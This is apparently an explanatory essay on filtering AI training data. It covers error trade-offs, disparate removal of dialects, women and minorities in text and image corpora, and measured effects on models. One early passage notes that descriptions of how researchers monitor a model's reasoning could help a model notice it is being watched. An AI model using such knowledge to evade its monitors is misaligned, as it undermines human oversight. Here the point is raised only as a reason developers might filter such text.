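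The distinction explains much of the evidence but not all of it. Before any further training or steering, Li and colleagues' models were less toxic when trained on less toxic text, and Tice and colleagues' filtered model made fewer misaligned choices. Removing examples of a tendency seems to weaken it at first. The disadvantage appears later, when the developer tries to train or steer the model away from that tendency.

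Many documents also belong to both categories. Tice and colleagues give the example of a detailed description of how researchers monitor a model's written reasoning. It describes AI behaviour but also contains technical knowledge that could help a model notice when someone is watching, and they think a developer might have good reason to remove it. Tests of harmful requests also mix behaviour and knowledge, since a model may fail to give bomb-making instructions because it refuses or because it doesn't know any.

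None of these studies removed both kinds of text from the same corpus and compared the results. The weapons and toxicity filters used different classifiers and thresholds, and the models differed in size and later training, so some of the contrast may come from these differences rather than from the distinction between knowledge and tendencies.

If the distinction holds, it changes the cost of a false negative. A missed document on weapons may supply the one fact the filter was meant to remove, whereas a missed toxic document may do little harm once the model has had its later training, and may even help. If keeping such a document is a net benefit, $C_{FN}$ is negative and deleting it is never worthwhile, however high the classifier's score. The conclusion is different for a developer who releases a model without later training, because users are then exposed to the model's full tendency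 to produce toxic text.

A single severity score is therefore a poor basis for deletion. SafeLM puts hacking instructions and racial abuse on the same scale, so one threshold applies the same trade-off between wrong deletions and missed harmful text to both. A developer could instead score them separately, delete hacking instructions that score above one threshold, and annotate or rewrite abuse that scores above a much lower one.

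## Whose writing text filters remove

The makers of C4, a cleaned web corpus, dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, slurs and sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this rule removed 42% of the documents in African American English but only 6.2% of those in the English most associated with white Americans. This gap is an example of disparate removal. Such a gap could mean that the filter makes more mistakes on one group's writing, that one group's documents contain more of what the filter targets, or both.

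### The C4 word list

C4's word list is a safety filter, meant to keep offensive text out of the corpus. It was first used to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words, and it includes ordinary ones such as "sex". Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without the filter. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because long documents match more often.

Web pages rarely record who wrote them, so the researchers estimated each document's dialect from its vocabulary. They used a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data on race and ethnicity.

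| Most likely dialect | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" also examined mentions of 22 identities, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

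The researchers sorted 100,000 documents that the list had removed into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% were removed as intended, because the list also targets slurs and insults, but it clearly removed a lot of ordinary writing.

### Checking the dialect labels

The 42% figure depends on a dialect model built for tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same model on C4. They counted 447,032 African American English documents without the word-list filter and 280,604 with it, so the filter removed 37%. They then asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to read some of these documents.

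The annotators found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents. They found them in 44.7% of documents that the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it gave at least 0.9. Many of the documents without them were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The annotators thought 51% of the documents in the filtered corpus that did have the features probably didn't come from a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect.

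So the 42% is the removal rate for documents whose vocabulary resembles African American English, and the rate for what speakers of the dialect write could be higher or lower. Deas and colleagues also have separate evidence that the list removes real dialect. They used a different tool to detect 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and all 17 were less common after filtering.

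### Quality and language filters

Many filters screen for things other than safety. A quality filter keeps text that resembles a chosen example of good writing, and a language filter keeps text in the language the developer wants. Both remove text that scores low.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied six quality filters and four language filters, but no safety filters. They used what authors said about themselves instead of guessing at their identities. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from it, and ran the filters on another page from the same site.

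One of the quality filters imitates the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users linked to. Filtering out the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages removed 33% of those by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. Journalists and game developers did best. Another filter, a set of rules about length, repetition and symbols, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% of those from sites about law. Across the five quality filters that use a trained model, pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower.

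One of the four language filters removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a basic check for English. Some pages contained names of people, places and products that the filter mistook for another language, and others mixed English with a second language. Subject matter explains part of the gap, since nearly 30% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial equipment and similar goods, a subject that scored badly everywhere. But all four filters still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length.

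Some differences did not favour the better-off. Individuals' pages usually survived more often than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web documents that the dialect model labelled with high confidence. Thirteen gave African American English worse average scores than White-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that treat Wikipedia as an example of good text.

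A difference in average scores is weaker evidence than a removal rate. Two groups with different averages can still lose about the same share of documents if the threshold is so lenient that it removes almost nothing from either. The African American English documents were also about a third shorter, and Lucy and colleagues found that most model-based quality and language filters give shorter pages lower scores, so length may explain some of the difference.

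### People named in the text

A filter can also affect how often a corpus mentions a group, regardless of who wrote the text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked for the names of real people in five samples of about 100,000 web documents each. They matched the names to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

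The tests covered five safety filters and two quality filters. One safety filter was the C4 word list, applied here to single sentences instead of whole documents. Perspective is a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity.

| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
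| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Most of the safety filters removed women's writing more often than men's, though Perspective at this high threshold removed both at nearly the same rate. The quality filters removed men's writing more often. They also could not replace a safety filter. The one based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but only about 10% of those the safety filters flagged, so it would leave the corpus with a slightly higher share of flagged text.

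The occupations of the people named partly explain the gap between men and women. Among Western women, the safety filters most often removed text about pornographic actors, an occupation that was not among the most common in the unfiltered text. Many of those removals are correct if a developer wants to remove pornography. Other removals are plainly wrong, such as those triggered by the phrase "married to", one of the hate-speech list's most frequent matches.

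Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. Most developers do not release enough detail for anyone to repeat their filtering, and the reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mention no method for removing harmful text. They found few attempts to reduce filtering's effect on minorities. For the Dolma corpus, for example, developers checked their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

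Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined four safety filters. Among sentences that at least one of the filters flagged, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of those with transgender terms and 48.5% of those with cisgender terms. These rates show which filter was responsible for a flag, but they can't show how often the list removes sentences with either set of terms from the web as a whole.

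Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences that mention one group, 8 of them because of the word list. They also flag 100 of 1,000 sentences that mention a second group, 50 of them because of the list. The list accounts for 80% of the first group's flags and only 50% of the second's, but it removes sentences about the second group more than six times as often. The audit's other three filters flagged transgender terms no more often than cisgender ones, so the result applies to one word list, not to safety filters in general.

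Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences from the audit and decided whether they would remove each one, considering the harm of both keeping and deleting it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged, including a description of how doctors examine warts. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this result does not estimate the filters' precision on the web.

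### Why one threshold removes different shares

The share of a group's documents that a filter removes is the denominator of the precision formula, worked out for that group alone:

$$\text{removal rate} = \text{base rate} \times \text{recall} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

Here are three invented groups with 10,000 documents each. Recall is 90% for all of them.

| | Base rate | False positive rate | Removal rate | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Precision |
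|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% | 3% | 4.7% | 180 | 294 | 38% |
| Group B | 2% | 9% | 10.6% | 180 | 882 | 17% |
| Group C | 8% | 3% | 10.0% | 720 | 276 | 72% |

The filter removes about a tenth of the documents from both group B and group C. It removes that many from group B because it wrongly flags three times as many harmless documents as it does in group A. Group C loses as many because it has four times as many harmful documents as group A, although the filter flags harmless documents at the same rate in both groups. An audit that reported only removal rates would not distinguish group B's case from group C's.

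The formula also limits how much of the C4 result base rates could explain. The word list removed 6.2% of White-aligned documents, so its false positive rate on them was at most 6.2%. If its false positive rate was no higher on documents in African American English, at least 38% of those documents would have to be offensive for the list to remove 42% of them.

That seems high, but it isn't impossible for this set of documents, which includes many rap lyrics. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought 28.9% of the dialect texts that survived the word list were inappropriate for a language model to generate, and the share was higher without the list. But they seldom agreed about which texts were inappropriate, and a text that a model shouldn't produce may still be useful for it to learn from. The C4 figures alone can't show how much of the gap is error.

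Better evidence of unequal error comes from comparing a classifier's scores with human judgements of similar text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, gave a model the beginnings of tweets in two dialects and measured the toxicity of its continuations. Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 72% of the African American English tweets and 59% of the White-aligned ones. Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They read only 100 continuations for each dialect, but the result suggests that Perspective's false positive rate was higher for text in or near African American English.

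Such errors often start with the training labels. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, point to two causes. People who label comments for toxicity are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake harmless uses of it for abuse. Real abuse also often targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in many toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words as signs of toxicity. Harmless documents that contain these words then get higher scores, so a single threshold removes more of them.

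### Fairness criteria that conflict

A developer who wants to treat groups equally has to decide which measure to equalize. Equal removal rates would be a poor choice if the groups' base rates of harmful documents differ, because the filter would have to miss more harmful documents from group C or delete more harmless ones from group A. Equal false positive rates and equal precision are more plausible aims. The first gives harmless documents the same risk of removal whoever wrote them, and the second makes a flag equally likely to be right for each group.

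Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why these two aims conflict. She was studying scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but the relationship holds for any classifier:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{base rate}}{1 - \text{base rate}} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{recall}$$

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With precision of 50% and recall of 90%, a group with a base rate of 2% has a false positive rate of 1.8%, while one with a base rate of 8% has a rate of 7.8%. The filter is then more than four times as likely to remove a harmless document from the second group. Groups A and C show the same conflict, since their false positive rates are equal but precision is 38% for group A and 72% for group C.

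Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves. They considered three requirements: the score is calibrated within each group, harmful items have the same average score in every group, and harmless items do too. No score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates of harmful items or the score predicts perfectly. Changing the threshold can't remove this conflict, because it exists in the scores before a threshold is applied.

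Neither result makes every disparity unavoidable. Groups A and B have the same base rate, so the filter does not mathematically have to make three times as many mistakes on group B.

### Four possible remedies

The simplest policy is to use one threshold for everybody. If scores are calibrated within each group, and wrongly removed and wrongly kept documents have the same relative weight for every group, this policy also minimizes the total weighted error. A document with a 5% chance of being harmful then gets the same treatment whoever wrote it. Critics can object that harmless documents from a group with a high base rate of harmful ones are still removed more often, because of what other members of the group wrote.

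Both conditions may fail, and then there is a case for group-specific thresholds. Suppose that a raw score of 0.6 means a 10% chance of harm in one dialect and a 3% chance in another. A single threshold on the raw score treats the two dialects unequally, and separate thresholds can correct for this. If harmless documents in a dialect are scarce, each one the filter deletes may also take more away from what the model could learn. When keeping a harmful document is 20 times as bad as deleting a harmless one, the threshold is a 4.8% chance of harm. If deleting a harmless document in the scarce dialect is four times as bad as in other dialects, the ratio for that dialect falls from 20 to 5 and the threshold rises to 17%.

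Setting a separate threshold for each group is difficult in practice because developers can't easily tell which group a document belongs to. Dodge and colleagues consider it infeasible, and ethically questionable, to infer an author's identity from a web page. A developer could set thresholds by dialect instead, but the standard dialect model was wrong about more than half of the C4 documents that annotators checked. Many of the documents given the more lenient threshold would be search terms and spam.

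Equalising false positive rates protects harmless writing directly when it is done by lowering the higher rate. Raising group B's threshold until its rate falls from 9% to 3% would save 588 of its harmless documents in every 10,000, but would also let through some more harmful ones. Lowering group A's threshold until its rate rises to 9% would also make the rates equal, but it would delete 588 more of group A's harmless documents in every 10,000 and save none of group B's.

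A better classifier can reduce errors for one group without these trade-offs. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests two ways of retraining safety filters for image-generator prompts. One uses equal amounts of training text from six varieties of English. The other treats toxic and harmless text in each variety as separate groups, and trains the filter to do as well as possible on whichever group it handles worst. The second method needs some examples of every variety, but not equal numbers, so it suits dialects with little labelled text.

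Replacing a crude filter may sometimes be enough. The fastText classifier that Stranisci and colleagues audited flagged transgender and cisgender terms at similar rates, while the C4 word list flagged them at different rates. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

### A shared cut-off in lung screening

American doctors faced a similar choice over who should have lung scans. In 2013, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommended yearly scans for people aged 55 to 80 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for one year) and who still smoked or had quit within 15 years. *Analysis of Lung Cancer Screening by Race After USPSTF Expansion* explains that African Americans develop lung cancer at younger ages and after less intense smoking. The same number of pack-years therefore meant a higher risk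 for a Black smoker than for a white one, and the rule left out a larger share of the people who went on to have cancer among Black people than among white people.

One proposal was to use separate cut-offs. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups* describes a study in which Aldrich and colleagues set the minimum at 20 pack-years for African Americans and 30 for white people, which narrowed the gap in sensitivity. In 2021, the task force instead lowered the cut-off to 20 pack-years for everyone and the minimum age to 50. *Impact of U.S. Preventive Services Task Force lung cancer screening update* says the task force made these changes to address racial disparities.

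The change helped only partly. *Comparison of the characteristics of the population eligible for lung cancer screening* used survey data from 23 states and found that the new rule made 62.4% more people eligible. Eligibility grew faster among Black people than among others, raising their share of the eligible population from 6.6% to 9.2%. Other national studies have had mixed results. A gap also remains. In one large group of patients with lung cancer, *Pack-Year Smoking History* found that 74% of the white patients but only 58% of the Black patients would have been eligible under the new rule.

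A better measure might close that gap. When the researchers replaced 20 pack-years with 20 years of smoking, however many cigarettes a day, more than 80% of both groups qualified. Someone who smoked half a pack a day for 30 years has 15 pack-years and fails the 2021 rule, but would pass this one. The number of healthy people who would also qualify matters, as it does with any lower cut-off.

In lung screening, people above the cut-off are offered a scan, so lowering it helps the group that the old rule missed. A data filter deletes documents above its threshold, so the same reasoning points towards a higher one. If a higher threshold halved the false positive rates of groups A and B, from 3% and 9% to 1.5% and 4.5%, the gap would shrink from six percentage points to three. But the filter would also miss more harmful text, and group B's harmless documents would still be three times as likely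 to be deleted as group A's.

### What happens to the models

Most of this research examines how filters affect the corpus, not how they affect models trained on it. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to do badly on text from and about minorities, but didn't train any to test this. Lucy and colleagues, Deas and colleagues and both teams led by Stranisci also measured scores or removals without training a model on the filtered text.

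The early evidence of harm to models came from ways of reducing toxicity other than filtering. Xu and colleagues either trained GPT-2 further on harmless comments or steered its output away from toxic text, then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. With one steering method, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another, perplexity on African American English went from about three times that on White-aligned English in the original model to almost 400 times at the strongest setting. Further training on harmless comments resembles filtering, but none of these experiments changed GPT-2's original training data.

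Welbl and colleagues scored C4 with Perspective and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the documents that scored below each of three thresholds. A threshold of 0.2 removed 15% of the documents, 0.1 removed 43% and 0.05 removed 78%. C4 had already been filtered with the word list.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting every kind of text, but the decline was larger for text by or about some groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered model was worse at predicting those about female actors. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, even though the unfiltered model had predicted these better than sentences about European Americans. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for White-aligned tweets.

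This is the most direct evidence that a safety filter's disparities carry over into a model, but the experiment didn't control for the amount of data, which would require training another model after deleting the same number of documents at random. African American English was already rare in C4, and a model might get worse at rare text first whenever the corpus shrinks. That explanation works less well for sentences about actresses, which the unfiltered model handled as well as those about actors. The thresholds were also very low. If Perspective's scores are probabilities, as intended, a threshold of 0.05 treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false positive.

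Newer studies show that models still handle some groups' language worse, but they don't show that filters are the cause. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 examples of queer slang and found that models were worse at predicting slang from African American and Latine communities than slang with no particular ethnic origin. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gave recent models, including GPT-5.5, the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English. Every model family did worse in African American English.

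Yang traces this gap to several stages of a model's development. Tokenizers, which split text into pieces, break African American English into slightly more pieces per word. Splitting all text into single characters did not close the gap, so the trained model must be partly responsible. The reward models that developers use in later training also score the dialect lower in some tasks. None of the experiments compared filtered with unfiltered training data, so how much filters contribute is unknown.

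Filtering may explain little of the scarcity of African American English in C4. Deas and colleagues report that the dialect makes up 0.07% of the corpus with the word list applied and would make up only 0.11% without it. They suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering. A developer who wants a model to understand the dialect would probably gain more by collecting good examples of it than by adjusting a threshold.

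## Image filters: changed thresholds, skewed data and a measured dose-response curve

Image filters can also remove images of some groups more often than others. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its filters for violent and sexual images had removed a disproportionate share of the images of women from the training data for DALL-E 2, its text-to-image model.

### Why OpenAI chose to remove too much

DALL-E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content, and set low thresholds because it cared more about removing all the bad images than keeping all the good ones. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can train a model further on images that a filter wrongly removed, but that it is much harder to make a model forget something it has learned.

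The filters removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of those images broke none of OpenAI's rules, so precision was below 50%.

OpenAI started with a few hundred harmful and harmless examples for each category, then improved the classifiers through rounds of labelling. To reduce false positives in some rounds, OpenAI set the threshold low enough for nearly 100% recall and had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the classifier got many examples of its false positives, and the labellers saw less disturbing material.

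These rounds could not find the harmful images that the classifier missed, for the same reason that the SafeLM audit could not measure recall. To find them, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and tested each on the rest, to learn which harmful images they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled images for similar ones and had people label them. This method finds only images that resemble a known miss, so unfamiliar kinds of harmful image could still get through.

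### Fewer women, and a correction

OpenAI tested the filters by training one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. When asked for explicit content, the filtered model generally produced less explicit images. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost exclusively men.

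The skew also appeared in the captions. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, so mentions of women fell by about 9% relative to mentions of men. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often (the base rate in the removal-rate formula) and that the classifiers may have been biased (the false positive rate). It did not measure how much each contributed.

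OpenAI corrected the skew by changing how much the model learned from each remaining image. In its simplified example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, so two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting each dog picture twice in training restores the balance.

To apply this to real data without listing every affected group, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. If the classifier gives a probability $q$ that an image came from the unfiltered data, the image's weight in training is

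$$w = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

An image with $q = 0.8$ is four times as likely to appear in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so it counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple so that it would respond to broad categories that the safety filter had thinned out. A more powerful classifier might have learned the filter's exact rule instead.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. But reweighting can't restore the variety that a filter removes. If a filter removed nearly every picture of women swimming, extra weight on portraits could restore the overall share of women without teaching the model much about women swimming.

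The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that OpenAI also changed the filters for the next version, relaxing the broad ones for sexual and violent images and adding narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. (The card calls this lowering the threshold, but the change made the broad filters remove fewer images.) This gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. DALL·E 3 also had classifiers that checked users' requests and the finished images, which made a miss by the training filter less serious.

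OpenAI also improved the classifier that checked DALL-E 3's finished images, partly by cleaning up its training labels. On one test, the false positive rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while recall stayed at about 88%.

### Stable Diffusion relaxes its filter

Stability AI changed its threshold much more abruptly. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced an open-weight image generator trained on data that the company had filtered for adult content with a detector from LAION, the organisation that produced the underlying dataset, LAION-5B. The threshold was 0.1, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* describes as conservative.

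The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, was worried about child abuse images. Fortune (2022) reports that he told users the company had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornographic ones. According to The Decoder, he said no critic had explained why it would make sense to release a model trained on both. A model that has learned both subjects may be able to combine them, so a pornographic image that the filter misses does more harm if the corpus also contains pictures of children.

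A few weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1 with the threshold raised to 0.98. The company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the first filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to generate people. The company said the new setting still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives.

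If the detector's scores were probabilities, the first threshold would imply that a miss is 9 times as bad as a false positive, and the second that a false positive is 49 times as bad as a miss. As with the two weapons filters, a difference this large suggests uncalibrated scores rather than different priorities. But both thresholds were applied to the same detector and dataset, so the second was certainly more lenient, though we can't tell from the numbers by how much.

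*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) helps explain why people disappeared from the data. It tested three similar classifiers on harmless pictures. One was the classifier that LAION supplied with LAION-5B, which appears to be the detector Stability AI used. At a threshold of 0.7, this classifier wrongly flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people, but 7.5% of the pictures of people in one set.

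In that set, its false positive rate was 17.9 percentage points higher for women than for men. If the 7.5% covers the same pictures, the rates were about 19% for women and 1% for men. Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. At Stability AI's original threshold of 0.1, the classifier would have flagged at least as many harmless pictures, and probably more.

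Stability AI made 2.1 by training 2.0 further rather than starting from scratch. The base version of 2.0 had trained for 1.4 million steps on strictly filtered images, and 2.1 added 220,000 steps with the looser filter, about 14% of the total. OpenAI was referring to this kind of repair when it argued that a developer can add wrongly removed images later.

### Who the DataComp filter excluded

Quality filters for images can also skew who appears in the data. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, studied the filter for DataComp, a public collection of captioned images. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption matches its image, and keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs.

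Small changes to such a cut-off can have large effects. According to Knowing Machines, 16% of the images in LAION-5B, which LAION built with a similar filter, score within 0.01 of the cut-off. Raising the cut-off by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million image-text pairs.

Hong and colleagues ran the DataComp filter on 12.8 million pairs. The filter removed captions more often when they mentioned LGBTQ+ identities than when they mentioned other identities. The researchers also used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate the gender and age of the person in each of about 11,000 single-face pictures. Overall, the filter removed pictures of women more often than pictures of men, and the gap was especially large for older women. Among children and teenagers, it removed pictures of boys more often than pictures of girls.

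The removal rates for pictures of men and women differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but the filter kept so few pictures that this had a large effect on the balance between them. There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The DALL-E 2 filters had a bigger gap in removal rates but changed the balance less.

| | Removal rate, women | Removal rate, men | Change in women relative to men |
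|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 filters, by caption word | 14% | 6% | −9% |
| DataComp filter, by detected face | about 75% | about 71% | −13% |

The balance between groups depends on the share of each group that the filter keeps. Keeping 86% of one group and 94% of another changes the balance less than keeping 25% of one and 29% of the other. A strict filter can therefore skew a dataset badly even when its removal rates look nearly equal.

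The filter also favoured English and Western sources. It removed about 52% of pairs with English captions, compared with 70% of all pairs, which raised the share of English from 35.5% to about 57%. It was more likely to remove captions in non-Western languages and images from websites in non-Western countries. Hong and colleagues also grouped faces by race, based on how CLIP represents them. The filter removed the Asian group most often, followed by the White, Latino and Black groups.

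Some of these gaps may exist because some websites have more accurate captions than others. The estimates of gender, age and race also contain errors, and Hong and colleagues don't claim that a person's identity caused a removal.

Hong and colleagues also estimated how much sexually explicit text DataComp's safety filters had missed. Among 400,000 of the pairs left after filtering, they read the captions from websites classed as pornographic, violent or otherwise unsafe, and found 211 that were sexually explicit. That is about one pair in 1,900, or nearly 7 million in the full collection of 12.8 billion. The real number is probably higher, because they read only English captions from those sites and did not examine the images. The CLIP filter removed 200 of the 211, although it was meant to check whether captions matched their images.

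### The same model trained on different amounts of unsafe data

These cases don't show how much a model's output improves as a filter removes more. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images.

The researchers started with 7.94 million AI-generated images. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe, in categories such as nudity, violence, weapons and hate. The researchers trained one model with all of the flagged images removed and another with them left in. For two more models, they added duplicates of the unsafe images to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%. Each model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. The researchers used LlavaGuard again to classify these images.

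| Reduction in unsafe training images | Change in unsafe outputs | Fall in unsafe outputs per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|
| From 9.6% to 5% | 26.4% to 25.5% | 0.2 points |
| From 5% to 1.2% | 25.5% to 20.6% | 1.3 points |
| From 1.2% to 0% | 20.6% to 16.6% | 3.3 points |

Each percentage point removed in the last step reduced unsafe outputs about 17 times as much as each point removed in the first step, so the curve is steepest near zero. It resembles the earlier invented curve that rises fast and then flattens.

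But a developer starting with this dataset would have 1.2% unsafe images, not 9.6%, and the curve bends less over that range. Friedrich and colleagues also trained a model on 0.6% unsafe images and tested it on 4,000 of the prompts. Cutting the share from 1.2% to 0.6% reduced unsafe outputs on those prompts by 1.6 points, and removing the rest reduced them by another 2.7 points. A filter that caught half the unsafe images would have achieved more than a third of the possible benefit. The difference between the two reductions is small enough that it could partly be due to chance.

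The difference between the 0% and 1.2% models is more certain. Friedrich and colleagues trained five versions of each with different random seeds, and the averages were 17.7% and 21.8%. A model three times as large gave similar results.

### Proportion, prompts and categories

Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the number of unsafe images matters or their share of the dataset.

| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
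|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

The first two models were trained on the same share of unsafe images and produced nearly the same rate of unsafe outputs, although one had eight times as many unsafe images. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe images in a smaller dataset raised the rate by more than five percentage points. This pattern did not hold for a dataset of only 100,000 images, where a 1.2% share of unsafe images led to 23.5% unsafe outputs, perhaps because the data had too little variety.

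All these models trained for the same number of steps, so a higher share of unsafe images also meant more exposure to them. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained the 0.6% model for twice as long. This doubled its exposure to unsafe images, but its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

If the share of unsafe images is what matters, false positives do extra harm. A filter that wrongly deleted half the harmless images would roughly double the share of any unsafe images it missed. Adding harmless images would lower that share.

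Filtering showed a benefit only on adversarial prompts, where unsafe outputs rose from 18.3% for the model trained on no unsafe images to 29.2% for the model trained on the most. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, with no upward trend. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, but a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would probably conclude that the filter did nothing. Many of the adversarial prompts came from platforms such as Civitai and reflect what users ask for there.

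Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the rise in unsafe outputs as the unsafe share of the training data went from 0% to 1.2%. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points, so it had about three times the effect of weapons per image. Hateful and self-harm outputs showed no consistent link to the share of unsafe data. A developer could reasonably set a lower threshold for nudity than for weapons and rely on other safeguards against hateful images.

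### What stricter filtering could not remove

Even with no flagged images in training, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe. LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues ran three more classifiers and kept an image only if all four labeled it safe. This removed another 14.7% of the dataset, but the share of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%.

| Filter | Images removed | Fall in unsafe outputs | Fall per 100,000 images removed |
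|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard alone | 96,000 | 4.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Adding the other three classifiers | 1.15 million | 3.0 points | 0.3 points |

The stricter rule removed 12 times as many additional images but produced a smaller gain. Even that gain is uncertain, because the averages for the five versions of the ordinary 0% model ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%.

One classifier, LlamaGuard-3, caused most of the extra removals. Only 1.0% of the dataset, about 80,000 images, was flagged by at least two of the three extra classifiers. Requiring that agreement would have removed far fewer images. Friedrich and colleagues did not train a model on data filtered that way, so nobody knows how much of the three-point gain would have remained.

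The researchers trained a model on about 1.5 million real web images, none of which LlavaGuard had flagged. 23.1% of its outputs were unsafe, a higher share than for the model trained on AI-generated images of which 1.2% were unsafe. The smaller size of the web dataset doesn't seem to be the reason, because a model trained on only 769,000 AI-generated images produced 15.3% unsafe outputs. The researchers did not vary the share of unsafe images in the web data, so the curve for web images could have a different slope as well as a higher starting point.

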